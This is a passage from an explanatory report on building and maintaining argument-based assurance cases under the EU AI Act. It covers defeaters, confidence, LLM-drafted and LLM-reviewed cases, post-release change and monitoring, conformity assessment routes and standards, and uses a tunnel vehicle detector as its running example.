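The provider would report 90% confidence in a detector that is probably unsafe in smoke. Multiplying the numbers avoids this mistake but lets an author raise the score by explaining less. An argument with 50 goals at 99% each would score 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, while a vaguer argument with five such goals would score 95%. Neither rule accounts for hazards that nobody thought of, because they have no goal and so no number.

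The published techniques are more sophisticated, but they also need inputs that somebody has to estimate. The 95% confidence in the detector's test results, by contrast, follows from the number of trials and some stated assumptions.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, argue that no single attribute can capture confidence in a case. They consider separately how well the evidence and reasoning support the claim, which challenges people have raised and resolved, and which doubts remain. These three findings are more useful to an assessor than a score, because the assessor can use a remaining doubt, such as one about smoke, to decide what to ask next.

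### Looking for defeaters

If confirmation bias is the main danger, the obvious remedy is to require someone to look for reasons the argument is wrong. GSN can already display these reasons, called defeaters, once someone has found them.

Eliminative argumentation, which John Goodenough and colleagues set out in 2015, builds an argument around defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. An author lists the defeaters for each claim and tries to remove them, and confidence in the claim grows as they disappear. If the author has found eight defeaters and removed six, a reader can see which two are left. The number removed means little by itself, because an author can add easy defeaters and then remove them.

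Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, also makes searching for defeaters a regular part of the work. Authors record each defeater and its answer, much as engineers record hazards in a hazard log. They can also write a countercase, an assurance case for the opposite conclusion. For the tunnel, a colleague would try to establish that the detector does *not* meet the Act's requirements, and would have the opposite bias to the original author.

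The method also asks how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. A simple way to express this is a ratio:

support = probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false

A detector that works at night might have a 95% chance of passing the daytime test, and one that fails at night might have a 90% chance. The ratio is 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06, so passing the daytime test hardly supports the claim that the detector works at night. For a night trial, the two chances might be 95% and 5%, which gives a ratio of 19. These probabilities are invented, and a real provider could only estimate them, but even a rough estimate would show that the daytime report is the wrong evidence for this claim.

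Independent reviewers are another defence, provided that they are competent and do the work. The Nimrod nominally had an independent adviser. Kelly warns that organisations often have people who can write a safety case but nobody with the skill to criticise it. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* has a topic paper on avoiding bias, which covers cultural changes as well as individual habits. A provider could, for instance, reward staff for each defeater that turns out to be correct. That would be cheap and would make it easier for an engineer to report bad news just before a product launch.

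### One defeater in the tunnel

Suppose the provider collects evidence for goal B2, that the detector finds at least 98% of vehicles that stop at night. Staff park vehicles in the closed tunnel 150 times, and the detector finds all of them. This supports the goal with 95% confidence, as long as the trials are representative of real stops.

A colleague whose job is to attack the argument looks through the photographs in the trial report. Every vehicle is one of the operator's maintenance vans, with reflective strips along its sides. The colleague writes this defeater:

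> The reflective strips may have made the vans easier to find than ordinary cars would be.

The result of 150 out of 150 is still true, but it may no longer support the goal. Philosophers call this kind of objection an undercutting defeater because it challenges the step from the evidence to the claim. A rebutting defeater would be a reason to think the claim itself is false. The provider records the objection on the GSN diagram, against the link between goal B2 and the trial report.

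To find out whether the strips matter, the provider runs 60 more trials with dark, unmarked cars. The detector finds the car in 55 of them. By Wilson's method, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 82% to 96%, entirely below the target. The provider now has a rebutting defeater for ordinary dark cars, so it crosses out goal B2. Unless such cars are rare, it also has to cross out goal B above it, because a detector that misses this many of them can't find 98% of stopped vehicles around the clock. The provider could retrain the network or improve the tunnel's lighting, and then test again.

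If the detector had found all 60 cars, the provider could have only partly answered the objection. Sixty trials without a miss support a detection rate of at least 95%, and the provider would have needed another 90 without a miss to support 98%.

A careful reader of an inventory file could have noticed the vans too, because the same photographs would be in the test report. The argument made the problem easier to state, since the goal mentioned all vehicles and the trial covered only one kind. More importantly, someone was assigned to look for such problems. An assessor can later see who raised each objection and whether any led to a change in the product, and would have reason to be suspicious of a log in which every defeater failed.

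People can record doubts in a safety case and still sign it off without resolving them, as they did with the Nimrod's open hazards. A provider should therefore decide before it starts work who can accept an unanswered defeater and what reasons that person must give.

### Arguments written by language models

All of this takes time, and a language model can write an argument in minutes. Sivakumar tested GPT-4 on this task and compared its output with three published safety cases. The generated versions were moderately accurate and had a high semantic similarity to the originals. Similarity is a poor measure of a safety argument, because "the detector works in smoke" and "the detector fails in smoke" are similar sentences. GPT-4 could also give different answers to the same request. These 2024 experiments are mainly of historical interest because current models are much better.

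*An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, 2026) tried a more realistic method on a real product, PATROLIoT, which uses cameras and sensors to detect wildfires. Its small manufacturer has to show that the product complies with the EU Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. No outside body has to assess it, as with most systems under the AI Act. An AI agent took one legal requirement at a time, searched the company's documents, refined its searches and wrote an assurance case in the Claims-Arguments-Evidence format.

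It produced 70 assurance cases for seven requirements. They contained 356 items of evidence, of which 307 (86.2%) referred to a source in the company's records. The other 49 may indicate gaps in the documentation that would be useful to find before an audit. Ikhwantri and colleagues stress that this figure measures whether a reader can trace the evidence, not whether the evidence is correct. An assurance case for the tunnel could score 100% by citing the trial report for every vehicle at night, even if it didn't mention the reflective strips.

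The researchers also trained a small language model to judge whether one statement supported another. On statements drawn from an independent auditor's records, it was right on 21 of only 24 pairs, or 88%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 96%. In a separate exercise, the manufacturer's product owner, who was also a co-author, reviewed samples of the model's judgements and agreed with about 42% of those from the most accurate version. The product owner could also answer "unsure". A model of this kind can detect that a conclusion does not follow from the statement given to support it, but not whether that statement is true.

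### Arguments reviewed by language models

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) asked four models to review four GSN assurance cases. They used three styles of instruction and four criteria, such as whether the argument was easy to follow and whether it could withstand criticism. They repeated each combination five times, which gave 960 reviews.

The models gave the assurance cases similar average marks but disagreed about individual ones. Kappa, the measure of agreement between raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, which is close to chance. These values somewhat overstate the disagreement, because Yu and colleagues used a version of kappa that treats marks of 2 and 3 as no closer than marks of 1 and 5.

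A human assessor then marked the reviews from 1 (best) to 5. With brief instructions, the average marks for usefulness were between 3.15 and 4.65. With step-by-step instructions and an example, they improved to between 1.9 and 3.9. DeepSeek-R1 did best overall. Its review of the safety case for an infusion pump flagged an unsupported goal about delivering too much of a drug and suggested suitable evidence.

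The models also made mistakes that would mislead an assessor. Some reviews mentioned elements that were not in the diagram. The pump's safety case used the label G3 for two different goals, and Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both lacked evidence when only one did. All four models sometimes overlooked goals marked as undeveloped, which ordinary software is better suited to finding.

Newer models have replaced all four, and they probably make far fewer of these mistakes. But even a model that made none would need the documents an argument relies on. The four models often criticised an argument for relying on documents that the researchers had not been able to give them. To review the tunnel argument properly, a model would need the trial photographs as well as the diagram, and somebody would still have to confirm that the photographs came from the trial.

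Models might be more valuable for proposing defeaters than for approving arguments. Ikhwantri and colleagues mention tools that propose defeaters, such as CoDefeater. A false alarm takes an engineer a few minutes to dismiss, whereas a mistaken approval could leave a dangerous detector in the tunnel. A tool that suggested 20 objections to the night trials would be worth using even if only one of them was about the vans.

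### When good writing is cheap

A well-written safety argument was never reliable proof of careful engineering, as the Nimrod shows, and language models have made it much weaker evidence.

Imagine that half of all providers do their engineering carefully and half do not. Suppose 90% of the careful ones submit a well-written argument and, without AI, so do 20% of the careless ones. An assessor who reads a good argument can then be fairly confident that its author was careful:

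0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.20) ≈ 82%

If AI raises the share among careless providers to 85%, the same good argument means much less:

0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.85) ≈ 51%

The assessor is almost back to the 50% they started with before opening the file. The figures are invented, but the effect does not depend on their exact values. The effect also applies to template sections, so it is not a reason to prefer an inventory.

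A provider that leaves the writing to a model also loses the thinking that people do while they write a safety case, which is supposed to be the source of much of its benefit. An engineer may be more likely to notice that vans can't stand in for cars when writing the justification than when approving a fluent one written by a model. A provider could reasonably let a model draft the routine parts and propose objections, and have its own engineers write the goals and answer the defeaters.

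Assessors should give less weight to the prose and more to things that are hard to fake. They could ask for the raw logs of the night trials, watch a few trials themselves, or pick a goal without warning and ask the engineers responsible to defend it.

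## Keeping the file valid when data, model or use change

An assessor who watches a night trial sees how the detector performs on that night, but the tunnel's operator may use it for ten or fifteen years. In that time the traffic will change, the provider will retrain the network, and somebody will probably replace the cameras. Any of these changes can make a good test report irrelevant.

### What the Act requires after release

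*Article 11*, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires the provider to write the Annex IV file before release and keep it up to date. *Article 18*, as reproduced on RGPD's data-protection website, requires the provider to keep the file available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into use, along with the quality management documents, the declaration of conformity and any decisions or approved changes from a notified body.

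A detector sold in 2028 and used until 2043 could outlast this period by five years. The article also doesn't mention superseded versions of the file. After a crash, investigators would need the version that was current on the day, so a careful provider would keep a dated copy of each version.

Three parts of Annex IV deal with change. Point 2(f) covers planned changes, point 6 covers changes the provider has made, and point 9 covers monitoring. Point 2(g) requires signed test reports for the planned changes too.

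Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, the monitoring must let the provider evaluate the system's "continuous compliance" throughout its life. The data can come from deployers or other sources. For the tunnel, most would have to come from the operator, whose staff and patrols learn about missed vehicles first.

The original Act gave the Commission the power to impose a standard template for the monitoring plan. The 2026 amendment removed this power, partly so that providers could tailor monitoring to their own organisation, according to the amendment's preamble. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The rules apply to the tunnel detector only three months later, so a provider that waits for the template will have little time to agree with the operator on who reports what.

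Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply have a grace period. The provider can keep selling units of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. A significant change to the design ends the grace period, so some providers will write their first Annex IV file because they want to update an old product.

### When a change needs a new assessment

A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment, and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a system modified in this way needs a new conformity assessment, even if it stays with the same operator. The article exempts planned changes to systems that keep learning in use, if the provider assessed those changes at the start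 and described them under point 2(f).

The tunnel's network doesn't learn in use. Its provider retrains it and installs the new version, and so has to rely on the general definition of substantial modification, which also excludes planned changes. Schnurr (2026) supports this reading in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, where he says an update to a hospital system is unlikely to be a substantial modification if it follows a change plan declared in advance. He wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank whose series on the subject had support from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

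Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the original assessment. A provider might be tempted to declare that it "may retrain the network on new footage" and never reassess anything. In an argument-structured file, the plan becomes a goal that needs evidence, for example:

> Any retrained version still meets goals B to D if it uses footage from the same cameras and finds at least 98% of the stops in a fresh test set.

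The provider could support this with records showing that earlier versions which passed such a test also did well in the tunnel, but it would struggle to find evidence for the vaguer declaration.

Unplanned changes are harder to classify. In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer uses a vendor-provided setting to lower the shortlist cut-off in its recruitment tool. The tool's risks may shift even though its code and training data have not changed. In another, the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one, which significantly affects the tool's accuracy. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's preamble, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. It refers to changes that "may affect" compliance, while the Act's definition covers only changes that do affect it. The European Commission must issue guidelines on the subject, which were still in preparation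 in June 2026.

Anyone who makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system. If the tunnel's operator made one, it would have to produce its own Annex IV file. Under the 2026 amendment, the original provider would have to supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the operator technical access for testing.

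A new assessment doesn't require the provider to repeat every test. Schnurr cites the *Blue Guide*, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, which says that manufacturers need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. A provider that can show which aspects are unaffected therefore saves money.

### Replacing the tunnel's cameras

Suppose the provider has solved the problem with dark cars, supported the night-time goal with new trials and released the detector. Two years later the operator replaces the cameras with ones that have a different lens and correct brightness automatically. All the footage in the current dataset, version 4, came from the old cameras.

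GSN's arrows run from goals down to evidence, and a change analysis traces them in reverse, from evidence up to goals. The provider used dataset version 4 for its daytime and night-time detection reports. Those reports support goals B1 and B2, which support goal B, that the detector finds at least 98% of stopped vehicles. Goal B supports the Article 15 goal, which supports the top goal. The dataset records also support the Article 10 goal, that the footage is representative of the tunnel.

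The system description, a context box beside the top goal, also names the cameras. Because context applies to everything below it, the provider has to consider every goal:

| Goal | What the new cameras could change | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10, representative footage | The images differ from those in the dataset | Film with the new cameras and compare the images |
| B1 and B2, detection by day and night | The network may miss vehicles in the new images | Repeat both detection tests |
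| C, false lane closures | Brightness correction may make reflections look like vehicles | Run the detector again without control of the signals |
| D, closure within five seconds | Images may arrive later or less often | Time the whole sequence from camera to signal |
| E, faults, dirt and smoke | The new lens may collect dirt differently | Repeat the fault trials and review the cleaning schedule |
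| F, security | The cameras have new software and network connections | Test the cameras' security |
| G, future performance | The monitoring limits reflect the old cameras | Set new limits from the new tests |
| Articles 12 to 14, logs, instructions and oversight | Staff may see different pictures or warnings | Check the logs, update the instructions and repeat exercises if the display has changed |

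Goal A, that 98% is an appropriate target, doesn't depend on the cameras. The tests of the signal controller alone also remain valid. The provider can leave both out of the new test programme and use the argument to explain why.

If the camera model is attached to the top goal, every camera change calls the whole argument into question. The provider could make the next analysis quicker by attaching it only to the goals that depend on it. But if the provider forgot to attach it to goal D, nobody following the links would think to time the new cameras.

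The new cameras may not legally count as a modification. If they belong to the operator and the detector's software stays the same, arguably nobody has changed the AI system. Schnurr describes a similar gap in a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses those scores to set its alarm thresholds afterwards. A planned update to the first can make the second less reliable, although neither has undergone a substantial modification. So even if the tunnel's provider decides that no new assessment is necessary, it still has to monitor continuous compliance, and to do that it needs to know which goals still hold.

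### The same change in an inventory file

With an inventory file, the provider would probably start by searching for the old camera model. It would find the descriptions of the hardware, architecture and training data, and could update them. It would also record the change under point 6, which has its own heading in AESIA's documentation guide.

If the inventory's dataset entry names the cameras and each test report names its dataset, the provider can trace the change to the detection reports as quickly as with GSN. RAD-AI's model registry and operational view record much of this information.

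That trail ends at the test reports. The provider still has to work out which conclusions depended on them and what else the cameras affect. An engineer who built the detector would probably remember that its reaction time depends on how often images arrive, but a successor five years later might not. For this change, adding a camera replacement checklist to the inventory would work about as well as the argument, but the provider would need another checklist for each other kind of change it could foresee.

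### Indicators that test a claim

The operator knows when it replaces the cameras, but drift can go unnoticed. Drivers might gradually switch to vehicles with brighter headlights, or a new warehouse might bring more lorries. Safety performance indicators are meant to show when such changes undermine a claim, ideally before anyone gets hurt. In the person-detection example from Locherer and colleagues, the indicator counts the consecutive frames in which the system misses a person, with a limit such as five.

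Two systems with the same detection rate can have very different results on this indicator. Suppose both detect a person in 95% of frames. The first misses every twentieth frame, which does little harm because it finds the person again in the next one. The second misses the person for five seconds in a row out of every hundred, which is long enough for a machine to hit someone, and only this system would exceed the limit. If misses were independent, with a 5% chance in each frame, the chance of missing any given five frames in a row would be about one in three million (0.05^5), so a run of five is good evidence that something is wrong.

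The tunnel's provider could choose an indicator for each important goal or assumption:

- **Staff clean the lenses every month:** the sharpness of each camera's image.
- **The test footage represents the traffic:** the current share of lorries and motorcycles, compared with their share in the footage.
- **The detector causes at most two false lane closures a month:** closures that staff reverse because the lane was clear.
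- **The detector finds at least 98% of stopped vehicles:** vehicles that patrols, drivers or control-room staff report and the detector missed.

The first two can give a warning before the detector misses anything.

### How many misses are too many?

Some misses will happen by chance, so the provider has to decide how many should trigger an investigation. An earlier version of the detector missed 5% of its test stops. Suppose a quieter tunnel had accepted that rate, and 60 vehicles have now stopped there. The expected number of misses is three. If the true miss rate is still 5% and the stops are independent, the probability of exactly k misses is:

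P(k) = C(60, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(60 − k)

Here C(60, k) is the number of ways to choose k stops out of 60. The probability of eight or more misses is:

1 − [P(0) + P(1) + … + P(7)] ≈ 0.0098

An unchanged detector would therefore reach eight misses in about 1% of such groups of 60 stops. Eight misses are a good reason to investigate, but they don't mean there is a 99% chance that the detector has got worse, because that chance also depends on how likely a decline was in the first place.

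The provider should also check how often the limit would reveal a real decline:

| Investigate after | Miss rate still 5% | Miss rate now 10% | Miss rate now 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more misses in 60 stops | 8% | 56% | 99% |
| 8 or more misses in 60 stops | 1% | 25% | 93% |

With a limit of eight, the provider would overlook a doubling of the miss rate three times out of four. Six is probably the better limit, because a needless investigation does much less harm than a crash. For the current detector, which should miss no more than 2% of vehicles, five or more misses in 60 stops would have a probability of only 0.7%.

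These calculations assume that the provider checks each group of 60 stops once. If it checks the latest 60 after every new stop, it will have more false alarms. The provider also needs the operator to report every miss. If the operator reports only half, a true miss rate of 10% will look like 5%.

Collecting the first group of 60 real stops would also take more than a year, because about 50 vehicles a year stop in the example tunnel's lanes. The operator could add staged stops during night closures, although these wouldn't reveal a daytime problem.

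### Safety cases that update themselves

A dynamic safety case connects its claims to live data and changes as new results arrive. Lee and colleagues propose a pattern for this with the top claim that "AI system X remains acceptably safe after update U". Four kinds of support sit underneath:

- The developer followed a formal procedure for making and reversing updates.
- The new version shows no statistically significant decline on safety tests.
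- The safety performance indicators remain within limits set in advance.
- Records show that the developer revalidated the updated safety case and that somebody approved it.

The second is weaker than it sounds. If the old detector found 99 of 100 test vehicles and the new one found 94, the new version missed six times as many, but the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Small declines can also add up if the provider compares each version only with the last. A detector that loses half a percentage point at every update falls from 99% to 97% in four updates. The provider should therefore also test each version against the original 98% target. Elsewhere in the paper, Lee and colleagues use a better comparison, in which the developer sets the largest acceptable difference in advance and must show that the actual difference is smaller.

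Most of the tools for running such a safety case are still only proposed. Lee and colleagues describe a builder that imports new test and monitoring results, a validator that regulators or outside assessors use to check the case, and a registry that stores approved versions. Their case study, on government contracts, used a different pattern. Some of the pieces already exist. In the wildfire-detection project, for example, an AI agent assembled assurance cases from a company's records.

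The main objection to an argument that updates automatically is that nobody might review it. Lee and colleagues include human approval, but this helps only if the approver has time to read what changed. The Nimrod's independent adviser approved reports it had not read, and someone who receives an updated argument every few days is even more likely to do the same.

A sensible compromise would let software withdraw a claim but not restore it. If misses reached the limit, the software would mark goal B as doubtful and alert the provider and the operator. Only a named engineer could remove the mark, replace the evidence or reword the goal, and the engineer would have to record the reason. The software should also mark the goal if reports stop arriving, because patrols might still be seeing misses but no longer reporting them.

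### Reviews on a fixed date

British nuclear operators must review their safety cases when something changes and also periodically, normally at least every ten years. Neither Article 11 nor Article 72 of the AI Act sets an interval for reviewing the whole file. A provider that retrains a detector twice a year could produce 20 versions in ten years, so an annual review would make more sense.

A review on a fixed date can reveal problems that the indicators miss. Suppose traffic grows until 100 vehicles a year stop in the tunnel instead of 50. The detector still finds 98% of them, so goal B holds and the indicators show no problem. But the detector now misses about two vehicles a year instead of one, and the reasons for accepting a 98% target may no longer be good enough. A reviewer would notice this by checking goal A against the latest traffic figures.

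### The cost of upkeep

Suppose the argument cites 40 documents, and each has a 5% chance of going out of date in a given year without anyone noticing. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one goes out of date is:

1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 87%

An inventory of the same 40 documents would have the same problem, but the argument also has links to maintain. A link breaks if the provider renumbers the documents or removes the section that a goal cites, which is annoying but easy to notice. A link that still works can be more dangerous. If the evidence for goal B is "the latest detection report", the link will open the newest report even if the detection rate there is 96% and the rate stated in the goal is still 98%. Each link should therefore point to a specific version of a document.

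Software can do much of the routine checking. For each link between a goal and a document, a tool can store the document's version number and the date when somebody last judged that it supported the goal. When an engineer uploads a new version, the tool can flag every goal that depends on the old one. A spreadsheet might be enough for a ten-page argument.

If correcting a spelling mistake flags a dozen goals, engineers will soon clear flags without reading the documents. The person who uploads a new version of a document could state whether it changes a result, a method or only the wording, and the tool could ignore changes of wording. An engineer still has to judge whether a new result supports the old goal. A provider that can't spare an engineer for this should write a shorter argument, because an assessor could easily mistake an out-of-date argument for a current one.

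## Who checks the file

An out-of-date argument could mislead an assessor, but no outside assessor has to read the tunnel detector's file before the product goes on sale. The provider assesses its own system, signs the declaration of conformity and starts selling. By contrast, a British nuclear licensee has to satisfy ONR, a single expert regulator that can withhold permission to operate. Licensees write their safety cases for that regulator, which raises the question of how useful the format is without such a reader.

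### Who assesses which system

Article 43 sets out the assessment routes. The EU rewrote its part on products in July 2026.

| System | Who assesses it before release |
|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, including the tunnel detector and the tool that screens CVs | The provider alone, under Annex VI |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider alone or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
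| Other biometrics | A notified body, under Annex VII |
| Products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product law designates, usually a notified body, with checks from the AI Act added |
| Products under the laws in Section B, such as machinery and aircraft | Whoever the sector's own law designates |

Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself when standards are missing. If a biometric system needs outside assessment and is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority, which is the public authority that checks products already on sale, assesses it instead of a notified body.

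The internal procedure in Annex VI has three steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements. It then verifies that the design process and the monitoring after release match the documentation. The annex does not require the person who does this to be independent of the people who built the system or wrote the file.

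The second step is hard to do properly with only an inventory. Someone at the company has to decide whether 1,978 out of 2,000 daytime stops shows an appropriate level of accuracy for a tunnel that is open at night. If that person writes down the reasons, the company already has most of an argument.

The Commission can extend all or part of the notified-body procedure to the other areas of Annex III. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Until the Commission acts, the detector's provider can hire an outside reviewer, but no law requires the provider to act on the reviewer's findings.

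For some systems, the EU does have something closer to a central regulator. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Commission's AI Office now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If such a system needs an outside assessment before release, the Commission is responsible for carrying it out.

### What a notified body can demand

Under *Annex VII*, as reproduced by the European Commission, a notified body assesses both the provider's quality management system and the Annex IV file. Its powers go well beyond reading:

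- It gets full access to the training, validation and testing data where relevant, limited to what it needs for the job.
- It can require further evidence or further tests.
- If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
- It can obtain the trained model, including its parameters, but only after every other reasonable means of checking has proved insufficient.
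- It can visit the premises where the provider designs and tests its systems, and it must carry out periodic audits.

If the system meets the requirements, the notified body issues a certificate. If not, the body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. A system that fails because of its training data has to be retrained before the provider can apply again.

Suppose the tunnel detector needed this assessment. If the file were an inventory, an assessor might ask for "more evidence on accuracy", and the provider would have to guess what was missing. If the file set out the argument, the assessor could ask for evidence on goal B2, night-time detection, and the provider would know to run night trials. In a refusal, the assessor could also identify the step that failed.

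A provider that wants to keep its model private has another reason to explain itself well. The notified body can access the model only when other means of checking have failed, so a file that an assessor can check without the model helps keep it private.

Unlike ONR, notified bodies are often private companies that contract with the providers they assess, and a provider can generally choose among them. Annex VII makes it harder to shop around by requiring the provider to declare that it has not lodged the same application with another body. But a commercial assessor still has more to lose from a reputation for strictness than a public regulator does.

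### Products under other laws

For products such as lifts and medical devices, the conformity assessment route depends on laws that legislators mostly wrote without AI in mind. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) mapped the routes product by product in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. They work for Germany's national accreditation body, which checks the competence of assessors, but the article gives their own views.

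EU product law has eight standard assessment procedures, modules A to H, and each applies to at least some of the products covered. Annex VII largely mirrors module H1, a variant of H that is rarely available under the product laws. Several of the other modules include no audit of the quality management system, so a notified body could examine a sample product closely without checking how the company would manage the next version of its network.

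The July 2026 amendment closes much of this gap. For Section A products, an assessment must now cover the quality management system that Article 17 requires, and the AI Act's rules on audits also apply. The amendment confirms that a manufacturer can still assess its own product where the product law allows this, but only if it applies harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which no manufacturer can do yet.

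Jacobs and colleagues found a more basic problem that the amendment does not fix. Under Article 6(1), a product's AI component is high-risk only if the product itself needs an outside assessment. Most custom-made medical devices do not need one, even in classes where mass-produced devices do. One of their examples is custom-made software that informs treatment decisions, where a mistake could kill a patient. Its maker does not need an Annex IV file unless Annex III covers the software.

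### Too few assessors

Locherer and colleagues mention a potential shortage of notified bodies for AI safety components. The July 2026 amendment contains several measures to speed up their designation. A body that wants to assess products under both the AI Act and a product law can submit one application and go through one assessment.

Bodies already designated under a Section A law can also assess AI systems temporarily, if the authorities have checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the amendment's preamble, this power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the rules for these products apply. A body whose application is still pending when the rules start to apply might be unable to assess AI systems.

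The number of notified bodies does not show how many can assess a machine-learning component. The amendment introduces codes for types of AI technology as well as types of product, so that a body's designation reflects its staff's expertise. Jacobs and colleagues report that European accreditation experts prefer EN ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, for bodies working under Annex VII. For some product procedures, the experts prefer a standard for management-system auditors, but add that those auditors must know enough about the product to make professional judgements.

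A shortage of assessors strengthens the case for a short, well-organised argument, because it saves the assessor's time. It also makes a persuasive argument more dangerous, because an assessor with three days for a file is more likely to follow the provider's reasoning than to look for what it omits.

### An argument without an outside reader

The tunnel's provider has to decide whether to write an argument that no notified body will read. The best reason to write it is that Annex VI requires the provider itself to judge whether the detector complies, a judgement it then states formally in the declaration of conformity. Writing the argument gives the provider a chance to find gaps, such as the missing night trials, before they affect a driver.

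The operator is another possible reader. It has no right to the file, but it can ask for the argument as a condition of buying the detector. Its staff know the tunnel better than the provider does, and might see at once that the test vans have reflective strips. A large motorway operator could insist on seeing the argument, but a small employer buying a CV-screening tool probably could not.

A market surveillance authority may also open the file later. *Article 74* gives it full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as it needs them. It can obtain the source code only if necessary to assess conformity and if other checks have been exhausted or proved insufficient. After a night-time crash, an investigator could start at goal B2, open the cited trial and look up the objections that colleagues had raised. If the file were an inventory instead,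 the investigator would first have to reconstruct why the provider thought the detector worked at night, perhaps after the engineers responsible had left.

Most files may never get even this late reading. Suppose an authority inspects one file in 50 each year, choosing at random. Over the ten years for which the provider must keep the file, the chance that anyone from the authority opens it is:

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%

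The inspection rate is invented, and a crash would make an inspection far more likely. But a provider that writes an argument mainly to impress the authority will probably waste its money.

The more serious objection is that nobody outside the company challenges the argument. ONR's inspectors can reject a licensee's claim, but a company engineer who rejects goal B2 may have to tell a manager that the launch will be late. Nothing then corrects confirmation bias. Ten pages of confident reasoning might reassure the managers more than a folder of test reports would, and the company could end up selling a worse product.

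This objection has less force because a provider with an inventory must also reach a conclusion. It has to sign the same declaration, so its managers need some reassurance either way. With an argument, a doubtful colleague at least has something specific to dispute, though whether the colleague does so depends on the company. An argument is a good basis for stopping the release if somebody outside the product team has the power to do that, but otherwise the provider would do better to spend the money on more night trials.

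### Written doubts and trade secrets

A good argument includes the reasons it might be wrong, and a company's lawyers may not want those in writing. Article 78 of the Act requires authorities to keep the file confidential, and a notified body's access to the model is subject to trade secret law. These rules help protect the provider from competitors, but the authority could still read the note about reflective vans and ask why the company sold the detector anyway.

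Leaving out the note would hardly improve this awkward position, because Annex IV already requires the provider to describe limitations and foreseeable risks, and the photographs of the vans would still be in the trial report. A written record is most dangerous for a company that noticed the problem and did nothing. A company that recorded the doubt, tested dark cars and changed the product has good evidence of its care.

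GSN modules also let suppliers keep secrets by publishing a claim without the argument behind it. The AI Act limits this secrecy by requiring a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies an AI model, component or service built into it. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. (Free and open-source tools and components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose AI models.) It could cover the evidence behind each claim the provider relies on, or let a reviewer trusted by both companies inspect that evidence.

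### What it costs

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost the supplier about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system, which it assumed was worth around €170,000. Verification could add €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of €9,000 to €14,500, or about 5% to 9% of the system's value. These figures are old and are based on a much simpler exercise than a safety case.

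An argument for the detector might take an engineer 15 days to write. At €600 a day that is €9,000, as much as the lower estimate for everything else. The number of days and the daily rate are both guesses. The night trials that the argument shows to be necessary would cost extra, but the provider would need them to support its declaration honestly even without a diagram.

If a company sells the detector for use in 20 tunnels, the €9,000 comes to €450 per tunnel, plus the cost of checking each tunnel's lighting and traffic. A company with one customer pays the full amount. Full-scale safety cases, such as the Nimrod's, are far more expensive.

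### When a standard takes the argument's place

A harmonised standard can save the provider much of this work. According to the European Commission's request to the standards bodies, the presumption of conformity applies to Articles 9 to 15, as far as the cited standards cover them. A provider that follows a logging standard could support the Article 12 goal with a single claim that it followed the standard, backed by evidence. It would not have to explain why its logs are enough, because the experts who wrote the standard and the Commission officials who reviewed it have already considered that.

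The presumption moves the reasoning from thousands of companies to one committee. This is efficient if the committee reasons well, but outsiders need to be able to check whether it does. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to get the standards bodies to work more openly.

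Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, a government site, counts 18 published standards and 35 in development at the joint CEN-CENELEC committee on AI. Most of the published ones give no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The following are the most relevant to an Annex IV file ("pr" marks a draft):

| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 (formerly prEN 18286) | Quality management | Published in July 2026 and cited in the Official Journal in October |
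| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft sent to national members for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft sent for comment in May 2026; publication listed for May 2027 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft sent for comment in May 2026; publication listed for January 2027 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In preparation |

The risk management entry comes from the draft itself, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The logging and cybersecurity dates come from iTeh Standards' catalogue pages for *prEN 18229-1* and *prEN 18282*.

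The timetable for the standards has slipped repeatedly. A presentation published by the Council of the EU gave August 2026 as the revised deadline. EN 18286 reached the Official Journal about three months after publication. If the logging standard is published at the end of May 2027 and takes as long, providers of Annex III systems will have about three months to apply it before their duties begin in December.

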